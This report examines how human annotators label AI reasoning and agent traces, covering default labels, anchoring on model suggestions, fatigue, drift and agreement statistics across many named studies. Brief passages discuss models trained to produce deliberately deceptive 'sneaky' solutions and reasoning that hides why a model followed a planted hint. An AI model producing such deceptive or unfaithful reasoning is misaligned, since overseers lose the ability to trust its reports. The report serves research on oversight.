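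According to Potato's documentation, the mode is for teams that want fast labels and assume errors are unrecoverable. That assumption fails when a model corrects its own mistake. If a model miscalculates in step 4 and redoes the calculation correctly in step 5, the program still marks steps 5 to 10 incorrect. Teams that expect such corrections can use the tool's other mode, in which annotators rate each step separately, though this requires more clicks and reading.

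### When a skipped step becomes correct

Potato stores an unmarked step as 0 when a project uses only two labels, and as null when it also allows "neutral". According to the documentation, developers who train reward models should treat 0 as a deliberate neutral label and drop null. If a developer applies this advice to a file from a two-label project and then, like Lightman and colleagues, counts neutral steps as positive, every step that the annotator skipped becomes an example of correct reasoning.

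The exported file may not show this. The example record in the documentation includes the item, the annotator, the labelling mode and the step labels, but not whether the project allowed "neutral". Projects therefore need to keep their settings with the data. A project that rates steps separately could also turn on the neutral option, even if it doesn't expect to use it, so that skipped steps remain null.

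The click-once mode doesn't allow neutral labels, so this solution isn't available. Projects that use the mode should also check what happens when an annotator finds no error. If the annotator clicks nothing and moves on, a sound trace will have the same row of zeros in the file as one that nobody read.

Annotrace, the workbench by Huang and colleagues, shows which steps still need an answer and never lets a model's suggestion overwrite a human decision. If an annotator edits a suggestion, the program records the new answer as the annotator's. But an annotator who reads a suggestion and agrees with it has nothing to edit, so the program can't distinguish them from one who never looked. A separate "confirm" button would fix this.

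Automated labelling also needs a rule for unfinished judgements. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used GPT-4o to find places where a model abandons its approach partway through a trace. They studied more than a million traces and recorded "no shift" if an initial search found no verbal cues, or if GPT-4o gave an invalid or low-confidence answer. They call this policy conservative, and it does guard against false alarms. But it also lowers the number of shifts recorded, and one of their main findings is that shifts are rare, at about 6.3% of traces. If the rule hid a third of the real shifts and there were no false alarms, the true figure would be about 9.5%. Their conclusion would probably survive, but readers could have checked how much the default contributed if failed judgements had been stored as missing labels.

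### Two hours per agent trace

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) labelled 148 traces of AI agents searching the web or fixing software. Each trace consists of "spans", logged operations such as a call to a model or a tool. Four annotators with software engineering experience went through the spans in order and recorded each error's location, type, evidence and severity.

Annotators took 30 minutes on average to label a trace from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, and 40 minutes for one from SWE-Bench, a set of software problems. Machine-learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds of about 20 minutes each, which brought the total to roughly 110 minutes per GAIA trace and 120 minutes per SWE-Bench trace.

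Forty minutes left about 74 seconds for each span in the software traces, which averaged 33 spans, and more than three and a half minutes for each span in the web traces, which averaged 8. The average raw log was about 287,000 tokens long for GAIA and 617,000 for SWE-Bench, too long for anyone to read in full in that time. Annotators must have skipped a great deal, though much of the text was probably formatting or repetition that they may not have needed to read.

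Annotators marked errors in 39% of the web spans and 19% of the software spans. They may have found fewer errors in the software traces because they had less time for each span. But different agents produced the two sets of traces, so the agents' error rates may also have differed.

Deshpande and colleagues paid $12.66 per trace, or about $19 to $25 an hour at the average times. A fixed payment gives annotators a reason to limit their time, since one who finished a trace in 20 minutes would earn $38 an hour. The later checks reduce the risk of rushed work if reviewers look for errors the annotator missed as well as checking the ones already listed.

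### Do few changes mean high agreement?

Deshpande and colleagues assessed agreement on 63 traces. The reviewers changed 5.63% of 444 software spans and 5.31% of 697 web spans, about 62 in total. Most of the changes involved a few error types, including wastefully repeated tool calls and unsupported statements. The researchers conclude that agreement between annotators was high.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the reviewers were revising existing labels instead of producing their own. A reviewer changes a label only after noticing a problem and deciding it is worth correcting. If reviewers became less careful, they would make fewer changes and this measure of agreement would rise, reaching 100% if they accepted everything without reading it.

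A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose annotators only decide whether each span contains an error, and they mark 29% of spans, as in the full dataset. Chance agreement is then about 0.59. Suppose also that reviewers change labels only where they would have disagreed working independently.

| Share of disagreements that reviewers correct | Disagreement between independent annotators | Cohen's kappa |
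|---|---|---|
| All | 5.4% | 0.87 |
| Half | 10.9% | 0.74 |
| A quarter | 21.7% | 0.47 |

All three rows are consistent with the reported changes, and the number of changes alone can't show which is closest to the truth. Crowdworkers in the experiment by Beck and colleagues rejected only 31% of suggestions that broke a conceptual rule, so the last row is plausible even if it seems pessimistic for expert reviewers. TRAIL's reviewers probably did better than those crowdworkers, because they were better qualified and had more time.

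The change rate does show that the review found mistakes, and the error types that reviewers changed most often indicate where the guidelines need work. To measure agreement, the project would have needed a second person to label some traces without seeing the first person's labels.

In *GRACE*, two annotators independently labelled every step of a trace. When they disagreed, a fifth person discussed the step with them and then decided the label. In *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents, a second annotator independently labelled a random 15% of the traces. Cohen's kappa for which step caused the failure was 0.73. A long trace has many steps to choose from, so two people would rarely pick the same one by chance, and the annotators probably agreed in roughly three-quarters of cases.

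*CodeTracer*'s annotators also did not have to read every step with equal care. They worked backwards from the failed test, asking at each point which earlier decision had caused the problem. They had the reference solution and could run the code. One person labelled all the runs of a given task, which came from 15 combinations of model and agent software. This saves time because the annotator learns the task only once, but a misunderstanding of the task could affect the labels for all 15 combinations.

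### Traces too long to read

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) faced a larger version of the same problem in *SearchAuditor*, for which they built a benchmark of 1,243 traces where a web-searching agent gave a wrong answer. The average trace has 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, and the longest has 476,600 tokens. At 250 words a minute, an average trace would take more than three hours to read. The four annotators handled about 311 traces each, so reading their share in full once would have taken each of them around 1,000 hours.

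To make the task manageable, Claude Opus 4.6 first read each trace, the agent's answer and the correct answer. It then proposed several regions where the critical error might be, with a reason and an error type for each. One annotator checked the proposals against the trace and wrote the final annotation. The annotator could move the critical step, change the error type or reject a proposal.

The guidelines are meant to keep annotators from simply accepting a plausible suggestion. Annotators trace the wrong answer backwards through the evidence and then read forwards to find the first harmful decision. They can see the correct answer, but they must justify their choice from the trace instead. They also mark a range of neighbouring messages, 4.3 on average, that would be equally defensible locations.

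The catch-all error type is "Unsupported Answer", which the guidelines allow only when none of five more specific types fits. An earlier, more detailed version of the scheme had several labels that annotators used too broadly, so the team merged and redefined them. In the final dataset, only 37 traces (3%) have the catch-all label. Annotators evidently didn't use it to save effort, though they could have saved effort by accepting the model's proposed type.

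Each trace had only one annotator, so agreement between annotators can't be measured. The final labels also don't show how often the annotator found the critical error independently and how often the model's suggestion determined the result. The experiments on suggested labels give reason to think the suggestions had some influence, but not enough information to tell how much.

Starting annotators from a model's proposals may bias their labels towards late steps. Liang and colleagues observe that a failure is easier to see in its consequences than at its source, so a model that goes through a trace once tends to choose too late a step. They designed their auditing system to counter this, but their annotators started from the proposals of a model that had screened the trace. In the finished dataset, 46% of critical errors are in the final third of the trace. The proposals could have caused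 this pattern, but it could equally be real, because some kinds of error, such as accepting an answer that violates a condition of the question, naturally happen late.

Liang and colleagues deliberately chose a screening model that wasn't among the three they later tested. But one of the three, Claude Opus 4.8, belongs to the same family as the screening model, and labels influenced by one model can favour related ones. Any advantage was probably small, since the strongest competing method ran on GPT-5.5.

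They also discarded 431 of the 1,674 failed runs that reached the annotators. Some had acceptable answers or incomplete records, and others contained several equally important errors, so no single step could count as critical. These exclusions make the remaining labels more meaningful, but they also remove some of the cases annotators would have been most likely to disagree on.

A small independent sample would have answered many of these questions. If a second annotator had labelled 60 random traces without suggestions and agreed with the original step on 70% of them, the 95% margin of error would have been about 12 percentage points. At three hours per trace, the labelling would have taken 180 hours, which is a lot of work but far less than labelling the whole dataset twice.

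Two annotators' labels aren't fully independent if both start from the same suggestion. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,794 coding-agent traces with more than 63,000 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations and cited supporting evidence. Two people then separately reviewed each failed trace and its draft. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 for the main labels. These values measure how consistently people review Claude's annotations, and agreement of that kind is easier to reach than agreement on errors found from scratch.

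### Marking a judge's labels

Some projects use people only to check a model's labels. FaithBench's *CoT Faithfulness Annotation Guidelines* cover a dataset about faithfulness, meaning whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. After a judge model labels segments of the reasoning, the guidelines ask annotators to mark each label correct, incorrect or unsure, and to use "unsure" sparingly.

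In one version of the task, the model follows arrows through a small network, always taking the one with the lowest number. The researchers know which moves it must have made to get the right answer, so the annotator only has to decide whether a segment shows the model making a particular move rather than just considering it. The screen shows the question, the move, the correct answer and the full reasoning.

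In the other version, FaithBench uses questions that contain a hint pointing to an implausible wrong answer, such as a professor's claim that Michael Phelps won the most medals at the 1988 Olympics. The dataset includes only cases where the model followed the hint. A segment is faithful if it goes beyond mentioning the hint and states or clearly implies that the model is choosing the answer because of it.

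Both versions help annotators by giving them a concrete question to answer, since nobody can directly observe whether an explanation matches a model's internal process. But annotators see the judge's label before making their own decision. The exercise is meant to measure the judge's precision, the share of its labels that are right, and annotators who accept wrong labels inflate the result.

Suppose annotators accept 95% of the judge's correct labels. If they reject 90% of the wrong ones, they will mark 78% of all labels correct when the judge's true precision is 80%, and 61% when it is 60%. If they reject only 31% of the wrong ones, those figures rise to 90% and 85%, so a good judge and a mediocre one would look almost the same. The instruction to use "unsure" sparingly could make this worse if annotators who can't decide tend to accept the label on the screen.

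FaithBench could check for this by mixing in labels known to be wrong, much as OpenAI mixed quality-control questions into PRM800K. In the version with known moves, annotators also see only segments that the judge has matched to a move, so their answers can't show how many relevant segments the judge missed.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) asks annotators to give their own verdict instead of checking a model's. They read the question, the reasoning and the final answer, and then enter 0 for unfaithful, 1 for faithful or 2 for uncertain. This avoids anchoring on a suggested label and gives undecided annotators a proper option. (Anyone who merges such datasets should check the codes, since 0 is a neutral step in PRM800K and a first error in the opening step in ProcessBench.)

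The instructions require annotators to briefly explain their decision only if they choose "unfaithful", which makes that answer more work than the others. As in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the extra typing could lead hurried annotators to accept too much, here by marking too many explanations as faithful.

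## Fatigue and drift over a labelling session

An annotator may judge the hundredth trace differently from the first, even if the form and the time limit stay the same. This change is called drift, and it has at least three causes: annotators get tired and check less carefully, they get better at checking as they learn the task, and they may shift their threshold for how bad a step has to be before they mark it as an error.

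Learning should raise sensitivity, specificity or both, while fatigue should lower at least one of them. A shift in threshold raises one and lowers the other, since a stricter annotator catches more errors but also flags more sound steps.

A drop in flags alone isn't enough to tell whether an annotator is leaving steps unread or has become more lenient. Suppose 10% of steps are wrong and a fresh annotator has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so they flag 13.5% of steps. Three hours later they flag only 10.8%. They may be tired, finishing 80% of the steps and leaving the rest on a default of "correct", which gives a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.96. Or they may still read everything but have become more lenient, with a sensitivity of about 0.84 and a specificity of about 0.97. The tired annotator misses 28% of the errors, compared with 16% for the lenient one.

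Traces with known errors would reveal a change in an annotator's sensitivity over a session. But when the default label is "no error", tiredness and growing leniency both lower sensitivity and raise specificity, so tiredness can look like leniency. A break may help to distinguish them, because rest should reverse tiredness but may not restore the annotator's earlier threshold for marking an error.

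### What shifts a threshold

Recent items can affect how an annotator judges the next one. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed they tended to give lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. Similarly, a doubtful reasoning step might look acceptable after several traces full of serious errors.

Thresholds can also change when errors become rarer. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people widened a category as its members became scarce, even when the experimenters warned them or paid them to be consistent. If annotators of reasoning traces do the same, they may start flagging minor flaws as the models they check improve.

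Some apparent learning may be a change in how readily annotators choose a particular label. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), people labelled images faster with practice, and their accuracy tended to rise, but most of the improvement was on "barrier-free" images. The same pattern would appear if people had simply become more willing to answer "barrier-free".

### Why a shared order confuses the causes

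If all annotators see the same items in the same order, researchers can't separate changes in the annotators from changes in the items. A pilot that Kirchner and colleagues ran before their 45-second experiment had this problem. Ten contractors judged solutions, including deliberately wrong "sneaky" ones, with a one-minute limit. Over a month, the contractors saw the solutions in order of training round, starting with the first.

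The contractors' accuracy on the sneaky solutions fell from round to round. The solutions may have become more deceptive, but the contractors may also have become tired or bored. If the contractors instead improved with practice, the solutions became more deceptive than the fall in accuracy suggests. Kirchner and colleagues suspect learning or fatigue effects and call the pilot potentially flawed, but in their abstract they still rely on it to claim that people become worse at judging sneaky solutions as the model is trained.

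GPT-4 also rated small portions of the sneaky solutions, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on the contractors. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the worst portion of each solution still scored very low. This suggests that the flaws became confined to fewer places, which would make them harder to find.

The random assignment in the main experiment makes it unlikely that tired contractors judged mostly one model's solutions. The four-hour cap limits fatigue but doesn't measure how much remains. It also gives contractors plenty of time to learn the task, since four hours is enough for 320 judgements of 45 seconds each. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), annotation times fell over roughly the first 25 tweets. With a very short cap, a large share of the labels could therefore come from people who are still learning.

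PRM800K probably has a milder form of the same problem, because the reward model that selected its solutions may have picked harder ones in later rounds. If the rate of "Bad" labels changed between rounds, the labels alone wouldn't explain the change, but the quality-control problems in each round help to. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) describes a similar check, with reference images appearing throughout the campaign.

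### Evidence from short texts and images

*Improving Annotation Quality*, a doctoral dissertation (Beck, 2025), summarises a study of how labels change over a task. The study builds on an experiment in which a large group of annotators judged whether tweets were hateful or offensive, with the two questions on one screen or split across two. Annotators became significantly less likely to label tweets as hateful or offensive as they labelled more of them, but the effect was small.

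Beck names fatigue and learning as possible causes of such changes. Annotators may also have become used to offensive language and raised their threshold for it. The experiment also provided some evidence that annotators judged a tweet as less hateful when it followed a more hateful one. For these reasons, Beck recommends presenting items in random order, but he notes that this conflicts with active learning, in which a model chooses the next items to label.

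A small average effect can hide a large change in a few people. If one annotator in 20 stopped reading halfway through and flagged nothing afterwards, total flags in the second half would fall by only about 5%. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives examples from CIFAR-10H, a set of image labels from 2,571 crowdworkers. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at first, stayed near-perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers chose these workers because they drifted, so the examples don't show how common such changes are.

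Drift can also build up over weeks. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues had three students label the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last. They used a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance, so with five labels, raw agreement fell from about 94% to 68%.

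Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that two of the students were partly working on "autopilot", because they gave the same label several times in a row more often in later batches. Across the three students, the average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9. But attentive annotators also produce runs. If tweets appear in random order and label k has frequency pₖ, the expected length is:

average run = 1 / (1 − Σₖ pₖ²)

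The final dataset is 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.62 identical labels. If a later batch were 10% positive, 60% negative and 30% neutral, the average would be 1.85 without any loss of attention. Longer runs are therefore only weak evidence of fatigue unless researchers account for the mix of labels.

The students' speed was also a poor guide to their agreement. Their median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to less than 9, but the largest speed-up came while agreement was stable. Agreement fell most sharply later, after their speed had levelled off.

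The time between the students' labels for the same tweet was the best predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues point out that deadlines and tests may have led students to spread out their later work. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the time gap from that of working on the project for longer. The near-perfect agreement within a minute could also mean that some students discussed the tweets, although the project had them label independently.

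### Showing the same item twice

Researchers can measure drift more directly by repeating items without telling the annotator. Zamaraeva and colleagues did this in their study of the phrase "rather than" in research papers. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying, legitimate or unsure. Each worked in a separate random order and completed two batches on different days. In each batch, 40 items from early in the order reappeared later, giving 80 repeats per annotator.

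One annotator kept 61 of the 80 labels and the other kept 67. If people are inconsistent, their labels should change about equally often in each direction, whereas drift should produce more changes in one direction. Neither annotator's changes are good evidence of drift. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four from it, and the second changed two to "annoying" and none from it.

However, the second annotator labelled 5.6% of the phrases from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, so something seems to have changed between the two days. Increasing tiredness within a session wouldn't explain this. The second batch contained a larger share of recent papers, where annoying uses are more common, but people tend to widen a category when it is rare, so this should have lowered the rate. The change could also be partly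 due to chance, since there were only about 14 annoying labels in the first batch and 40 in the second.

The hidden repeats couldn't have detected this jump because each item reappeared in the same batch. Even if the second batch had repeated items from the first, a rise of 4.4 percentage points would have changed a net of only three or four labels out of 80. To detect drift between days, a project should repeat items across days and choose many that are close to the threshold.

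Annotators' impressions may not be a reliable sign of drift either. The first annotator felt increasingly annoyed by the phrase, but labelled almost the same share of recent uses as annoying in both batches (11.5%, then 11.6%). However, all four of the 2019 uses they labelled annoying were in the second batch, so the impression may have been partly right.

Hidden repeats are harder to use with reasoning traces. An annotator who found an error in a trace will probably recognise the trace when it reappears, and labelling an agent trace again can take another 40 minutes. Projects could repeat short traces after a few days and use new traces with known errors to monitor work on longer ones.

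### Long and technical texts

Code review resembles checking a reasoning trace more than labelling tweets does, because reviewers look for mistakes in a long technical text. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 participants reviewed code with two unrelated defects in different files. Some participants saw these two files in swapped positions. The odds of finding one defect were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. For example, if 60% of reviewers would find it in the first file, about 35% would find it in the last. Position made no difference to the other defect.

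The researchers also analysed 219,476 proposed code changes on GitHub and found that files shown earlier received more comments, even after controlling for factors such as the number of added lines. Reviewers may have been tired by the later files, but they may also have run out of time or assumed that the most important files came first. The experiment is good evidence that position can matter, but it doesn't separate the effect of fatigue from other causes.

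Random order can balance these effects across whole traces. But a four-hour session fits only six to eight agent traces of 30 to 40 minutes each, so the balance may be poor for any one annotator. The steps inside a trace can't be shuffled, because annotators need to follow the argument. If all annotators read from the top, they will all be most tired when they reach the last steps. One annotator could instead work backwards from the result, as the annotators for *CodeTracer* did.

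### When tired annotators leave a default in place

The studies above didn't test how fatigue combines with a default label, but the earlier model suggests that a default makes a tired annotator's mistakes mostly one-sided. With "correct" as the default, the traces seem to improve over the session because the annotator flags fewer steps. Someone who flags 13.5% of steps when fresh would flag only 6.8% when tired enough to leave half of them unfinished. Tired annotators who have to choose a label may guess at random, which spreads mistakes in both directions and creates disagreements that an adjudicator can investigate. They may also repeatedly select the same answer whatever the question, a habit known from surveys that Beck describes as "straightlining". An annotator who always clicks "correct" makes the same mistakes as one who leaves that default in place.

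Giving each annotator a different random order makes some missed errors easier to find by comparing labels. Suppose two annotators finish every step in the first half of a session but, as they tire, only half of the steps in the second. Unfinished steps keep the default label "correct". If the annotators have a sensitivity of 0.90 on the steps they finish, each misses 32.5% of the errors. If they work in the same order, both miss about 15.6% of the errors, and comparing their labels won't reveal those. With separate random orders, one annotator is often fresh on a step that the other reaches when tired, and the share that both miss falls to 10.6%. This assumes that their lapses are otherwise unrelated.

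An "uncertain" option may reduce both fatigue and guessing. Ahmadzadeh, Adhyapak and colleagues (2025) recommend one in *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery*, based on their experience of a large project. They argue that without it, annotators may choose at random or follow their biases, and that they tire from constantly having to settle ambiguous cases. Beck cautions that annotators may also use the option to avoid making decisions, and that evidence of its value is unclear. For reasoning traces, it would at least let a project check whether "uncertain" answers become more common late in a session, and give those steps to a rested annotator.

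## How far annotators of reasoning traces agree

Agreement between annotators depends heavily on what they have to decide about a trace. The study by Yeadon and colleagues shows this most clearly, because its annotators answered several questions about the same solutions. The AI models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote these solutions in numbered steps for physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard test questions.

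### A pilot with 18 physics solutions

Before the main study, the lead author labelled nine traces as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently labelled 18 other traces. They judged whether the final answer was correct, which step was the first wrong one, whether the solution was coherent and what type of error it contained.

Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on the final answer and 85.9% of the time on whether the trace contained an error. They agreed on the exact first wrong step only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% when choices one step apart also counted as agreement.

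When two annotators choose steps one apart, both choices are often defensible. For example, a trace may skip a derivation in step 4 and state a wrong result in step 5. Under the rules, the error is at step 5 because leaving out a justification isn't a false claim, but a reader could reasonably place it at step 4. Agreement within one step is also more likely to happen by chance. In a ten-step trace, two people choosing at random would pick the same step 10% of the time and steps at most one apart 28% of the time. If all the traces had ten steps, chance-corrected agreement would be about 0.37 for the exact step and 0.50 within one step.

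In the coherence field, annotators chose the most common value in 95 of 103 judgements (92.2%). Nobody had preselected that value, but it worked much like a default label, since an annotator who entered it every time without reading would have matched 92.2% of the judgements. Raw agreement was bound to be high because even if the eight other judgements had each concerned a different trace, which would have caused the most disagreement, pairs of annotators would have agreed about 84% of the time. That is almost as high as the 85.9% agreement on whether a trace contained an error, yet chance-corrected agreement on coherence would have been slightly below zero.

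The solutions may have been coherent, and the annotators may have read them carefully, but the field couldn't distinguish careful annotators from careless ones, or good traces from bad ones. Yeadon and colleagues dropped it, along with the error-type field, where two categories accounted for 74.5% of judgements.

### False starts

The annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach and then abandons it. After the pilot, Yeadon and colleagues decided that proposing, testing and dropping an approach is not an error, but that a false claim made along the way is, even if the model later corrects it or never uses it.

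Suppose the first step of the baker's trace from the start of this report read "36 rolls is 4 dozen, though dozens are awkward here, so count single rolls", and the rest of the solution were sound and the answer right. Under the rule, the first-error label is 1, because 36 is three dozen. An annotator who asks whether the argument supports its answer would say "none". Two attentive people could therefore disagree about whether there is an error, and where, while agreeing on all the arithmetic.

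The rule also requires annotators to read abandoned passages as closely as the rest, which is probably the first thing a hurried annotator would stop doing. The most valuable cases in the main study were the 24 traces that reached a right answer despite an error. The rule affected eight of these, where the error was in an abandoned branch or in a claim that the model later repaired. Only two of the 24 had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer.

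Such passages are probably even more common in raw reasoning traces than in these solutions, which typically had 10 to 13 steps. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to reason at length stopped to check a recent step about 19 times per trace. Most of the erroneous steps were not used to derive the final answer. If a project's guidelines don't cover how to label such steps, each annotator has to invent a rule.

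### Physicists compared with AI models

In the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces, and two AI models labelled all 237. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed labels, GPT-5.5 challenged them and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also labelled each trace separately, and then Claude gave a final verdict. The table compares the physicists' labels with the result of this debate.

| Question | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
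|---|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 95.6% | about 54% | about 0.90 |
| Does the trace contain an error? | 79.3% | about 50% | about 0.58 |
| Which step is the first wrong one, if both named a step? | 51.4% | 15.1% | about 0.43 |

Yeadon and colleagues give the 15.1% figure for choosing a step at random. The other two chance figures assume that both the physicists and the models used each label as often as it appears in the final reference standard.

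These numbers give little information about how far physicists agree with one another. The team received 204 complete annotations covering 198 traces, so at most six traces had more than one human label. The physicists and the models could also make the same mistakes, particularly since GPT-5.5 wrote a third of the solutions it judged. Agreement between people was 43.4% in the pilot, but the pilot used different traces and annotation rules, so the 51.4% isn't evidence that people agree with models more than with each other.

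The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Of the 237 traces, 42 have a label decided this way. They include 16 of the 24 traces with a right answer and a hidden error, compared with 12% of the other traces. Those 24 traces are the most useful for testing whether a monitor reads the reasoning, and their labels depend most on one person's judgement.

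### Labels for what a step does

Other researchers have measured agreement on labels for the role or style of reasoning instead of its correctness. Lee and colleagues divided traces into short steps and labelled each one as, for example, planning, reasoning or reflection. They also labelled the links between steps, such as one step verifying another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.885 for the steps and 0.919 for the links.

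The conditions favoured agreement. The annotators were four of the paper's authors, and they all worked from the same division into steps, so they couldn't disagree about where a step began. The task also doesn't require checking the content, so an annotator can label "36 − 20 = 14" as reasoning without noticing the error.

The high alpha for links is still informative because, unlike high raw agreement, it isn't just a result of most pairs of steps having no link. If the traces had as many links per step as those the team later labelled automatically, only 2–3% of the 122,630 possible pairs were linked, so raw agreement would have been high anyway.

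Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, used eight labels for mathematical operations, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. Three annotators labelled each of 84 passages, and at least two of them agreed on 81 (96.4%). Fleiss' kappa was lower, at 0.666. Agreement between two of three annotators is a lenient test, because three people choosing among eight labels at random would reach it 34% of the time. If the annotators used the eight labels about equally often, all three agreed on around 58% of the passages.

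Agreement was much lower when annotators had to give a whole trace a single label. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026), two annotators classified the reasoning style of logic answers as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined. Cohen's kappa was 0.29 for answers from a model trained to reason at length and 0.15 for answers from a related model without that training.

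The annotators had also ticked boxes for explicit signs of logical language, everyday interpretation and uncertainty. When Ozeki and colleagues derived the labels from these boxes instead, kappa rose to 0.48 for the first model and 0.19 for the second. They conclude that annotators of the first model's traces mostly saw the same signs but combined them differently.

That explanation is plausible, but nobody relabelled the traces under a new scheme. The rebuilt labels also default to "undetermined" when an annotator ticked neither the logical nor the everyday box, so two annotators who both left the boxes empty counted as agreeing, whatever their reasons. With only 34 traces per model, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so the rise is suggestive at best.

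A scheme revised after a pilot needs testing on new traces. *BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) labelled behaviours that might lead a model to a biased answer, such as overthinking or unsupported assumptions about a social group. Two annotators first tried the scheme on 12 traces, where kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.80 across behaviours. After they used those traces to refine the guidelines, kappa on the same 12 ranged from 0.82 to 1.00. The higher values therefore partly measure how well they had settled those particular cases.

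Ramineni and colleagues later excluded two labels for which kappa between an AI judge and the human labels was below 0.3. This doesn't show that people disagreed with each other. One of the labels, "unresolved", resembles the coherence field in the physics pilot. The judge matched the human label 77% of the time, but kappa was only 0.07 because they would have matched about 75% of the time by chance.

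In *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), three people judged each item, answering questions about an AI agent's actions and its reasoning. Agreement (alpha) was 0.759 on whether an action was safe and 0.729 on the type of action, such as refusing or asking for confirmation, but 0.512 on how clearly the written reasoning recognised a risk. The researchers deliberately included items on which their AI judges had disagreed, so agreement on ordinary items may be higher.

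They also report an overall alpha of 0.742, above the 0.667 they cite as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Their figures are consistent with pooling the labels from all three questions. Two labels drawn at random from that pool usually belong to different questions and can't match, so chance agreement is only about 11%. Within the separate questions, it is about 26%, 20% and 54%. Using those values instead gives an overall alpha of about 0.65, just below the threshold.

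| Study | What annotators decided | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Links between steps | 0.919 |
| Lee and colleagues | Role of each step | 0.885 |
| Shang and colleagues | Safety of an agent's action | 0.759 |
| Shang and colleagues | Type of action | 0.729 |
| Jeong and colleagues | Mathematical operation in a passage | 0.666 |
| Shang and colleagues | Recognition of risk in the reasoning | 0.512 |
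| Ozeki and colleagues | Style of a whole trace | 0.15 to 0.29 |

The studies used different statistics, numbers of labels and kinds of annotator, so small differences in this table mean little. None of these labels requires finding a mathematical mistake, so an alpha of 0.9 on labels for each step's role gives no reason to expect similar agreement on first-error labels.

### A tie-break in the paper's favour

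Annotators can agree almost perfectly with each other while rejecting many of the labels they are checking. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted an error into a model's reasoning and made the model continue from there. A keyword rule and a language model labelled 21,238 continuations by whether the model ignored the error, noticed and corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer.

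Two annotators then independently labelled 500 of the continuations without seeing the existing labels. They agreed with each other on 97.4% (kappa 0.93), and always agreed on whether the model had followed the error to a wrong answer. But their combined labels matched the paper's on only 76.0%. Most of the mismatches were among the 119 continuations that the paper had labelled as corrections. In 86 of these, the annotators judged that the model had ignored the error.

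A default rule slightly affects the 76.0% match. The annotators disagreed on 13 continuations. In 12, one said "ignored" and the other said "corrected", and Jia and Mu chose whichever answer matched the paper's existing label. They excluded the 13th. They disclose that this tie-break favours the paper and can raise the match by at most 12 in 500, or 2.4 percentage points. Leaving out the 12 cases gives 75.4%.

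The effect was small only because the annotators rarely disagreed. This tie-break counts every disputed case as a match, so less consistent annotators would make the paper's labels look better. If they had disagreed on 100 of the 500 cases and matched the paper on 75.4% of the others, the reported match rate would have been 80.3%, or 85.2% with 200 disputes. A project can avoid this by giving disputed cases to a third person who can't see the existing label, or by reporting the match rate with those cases excluded, as Jia and Mu also do.

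### What happens when projects discard disputed traces

*ProcessBench* discards a solution if five annotators can't produce three matching first-error labels. This changes which errors the benchmark contains.

Keeping only the traces on which enough annotators agree favours clear errors over ambiguous ones. Suppose, with invented proportions, that half of all faulty traces have a clear first error, which each annotator names 90% of the time. In the other half, the first error is ambiguous, and each annotator names the leading candidate only 30% of the time. All other answers are scattered too widely to match. Two annotators would then agree on 45% of the traces, close to the 43.4% in the physics pilot. Requiring three matching answers out of five would keep 99% of the clear traces but only 16% of the ambiguous ones, so clear errors would make up 86% of the benchmark instead of 50%. A model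 that located 90% of the clear errors and 30% of the ambiguous ones would score 82% on the benchmark but 60% on the original traces.

The physics study shows a similar effect with real traces. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight AI models as monitors, and on average the models located the exact first error in 26.1% of the 107 faulty traces. The average was 38.2% on the 19 traces where the physicist's label, the AI debate's result and the final standard all matched.

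When the monitors also received the correct final answer, the figures rose to 37.9% on the full set and 63.2% on the agreed traces. Seeing the answer appears to add 12 and 25 percentage points respectively. The implied gain on the other 88 traces is about 9 points. A benchmark made only of agreed traces could greatly exaggerate how much seeing the answer improves a monitor.

Higher scores on traces where annotators agreed have two likely causes. The errors in these traces are easier to find, as Yeadon and colleagues point out, and the labels are probably more reliable, so fewer correct answers count as wrong. The data can't separate these causes. The comparison also rests on only 19 agreed traces, and some of the other 88 lacked a physicist's label rather than having a disputed one.

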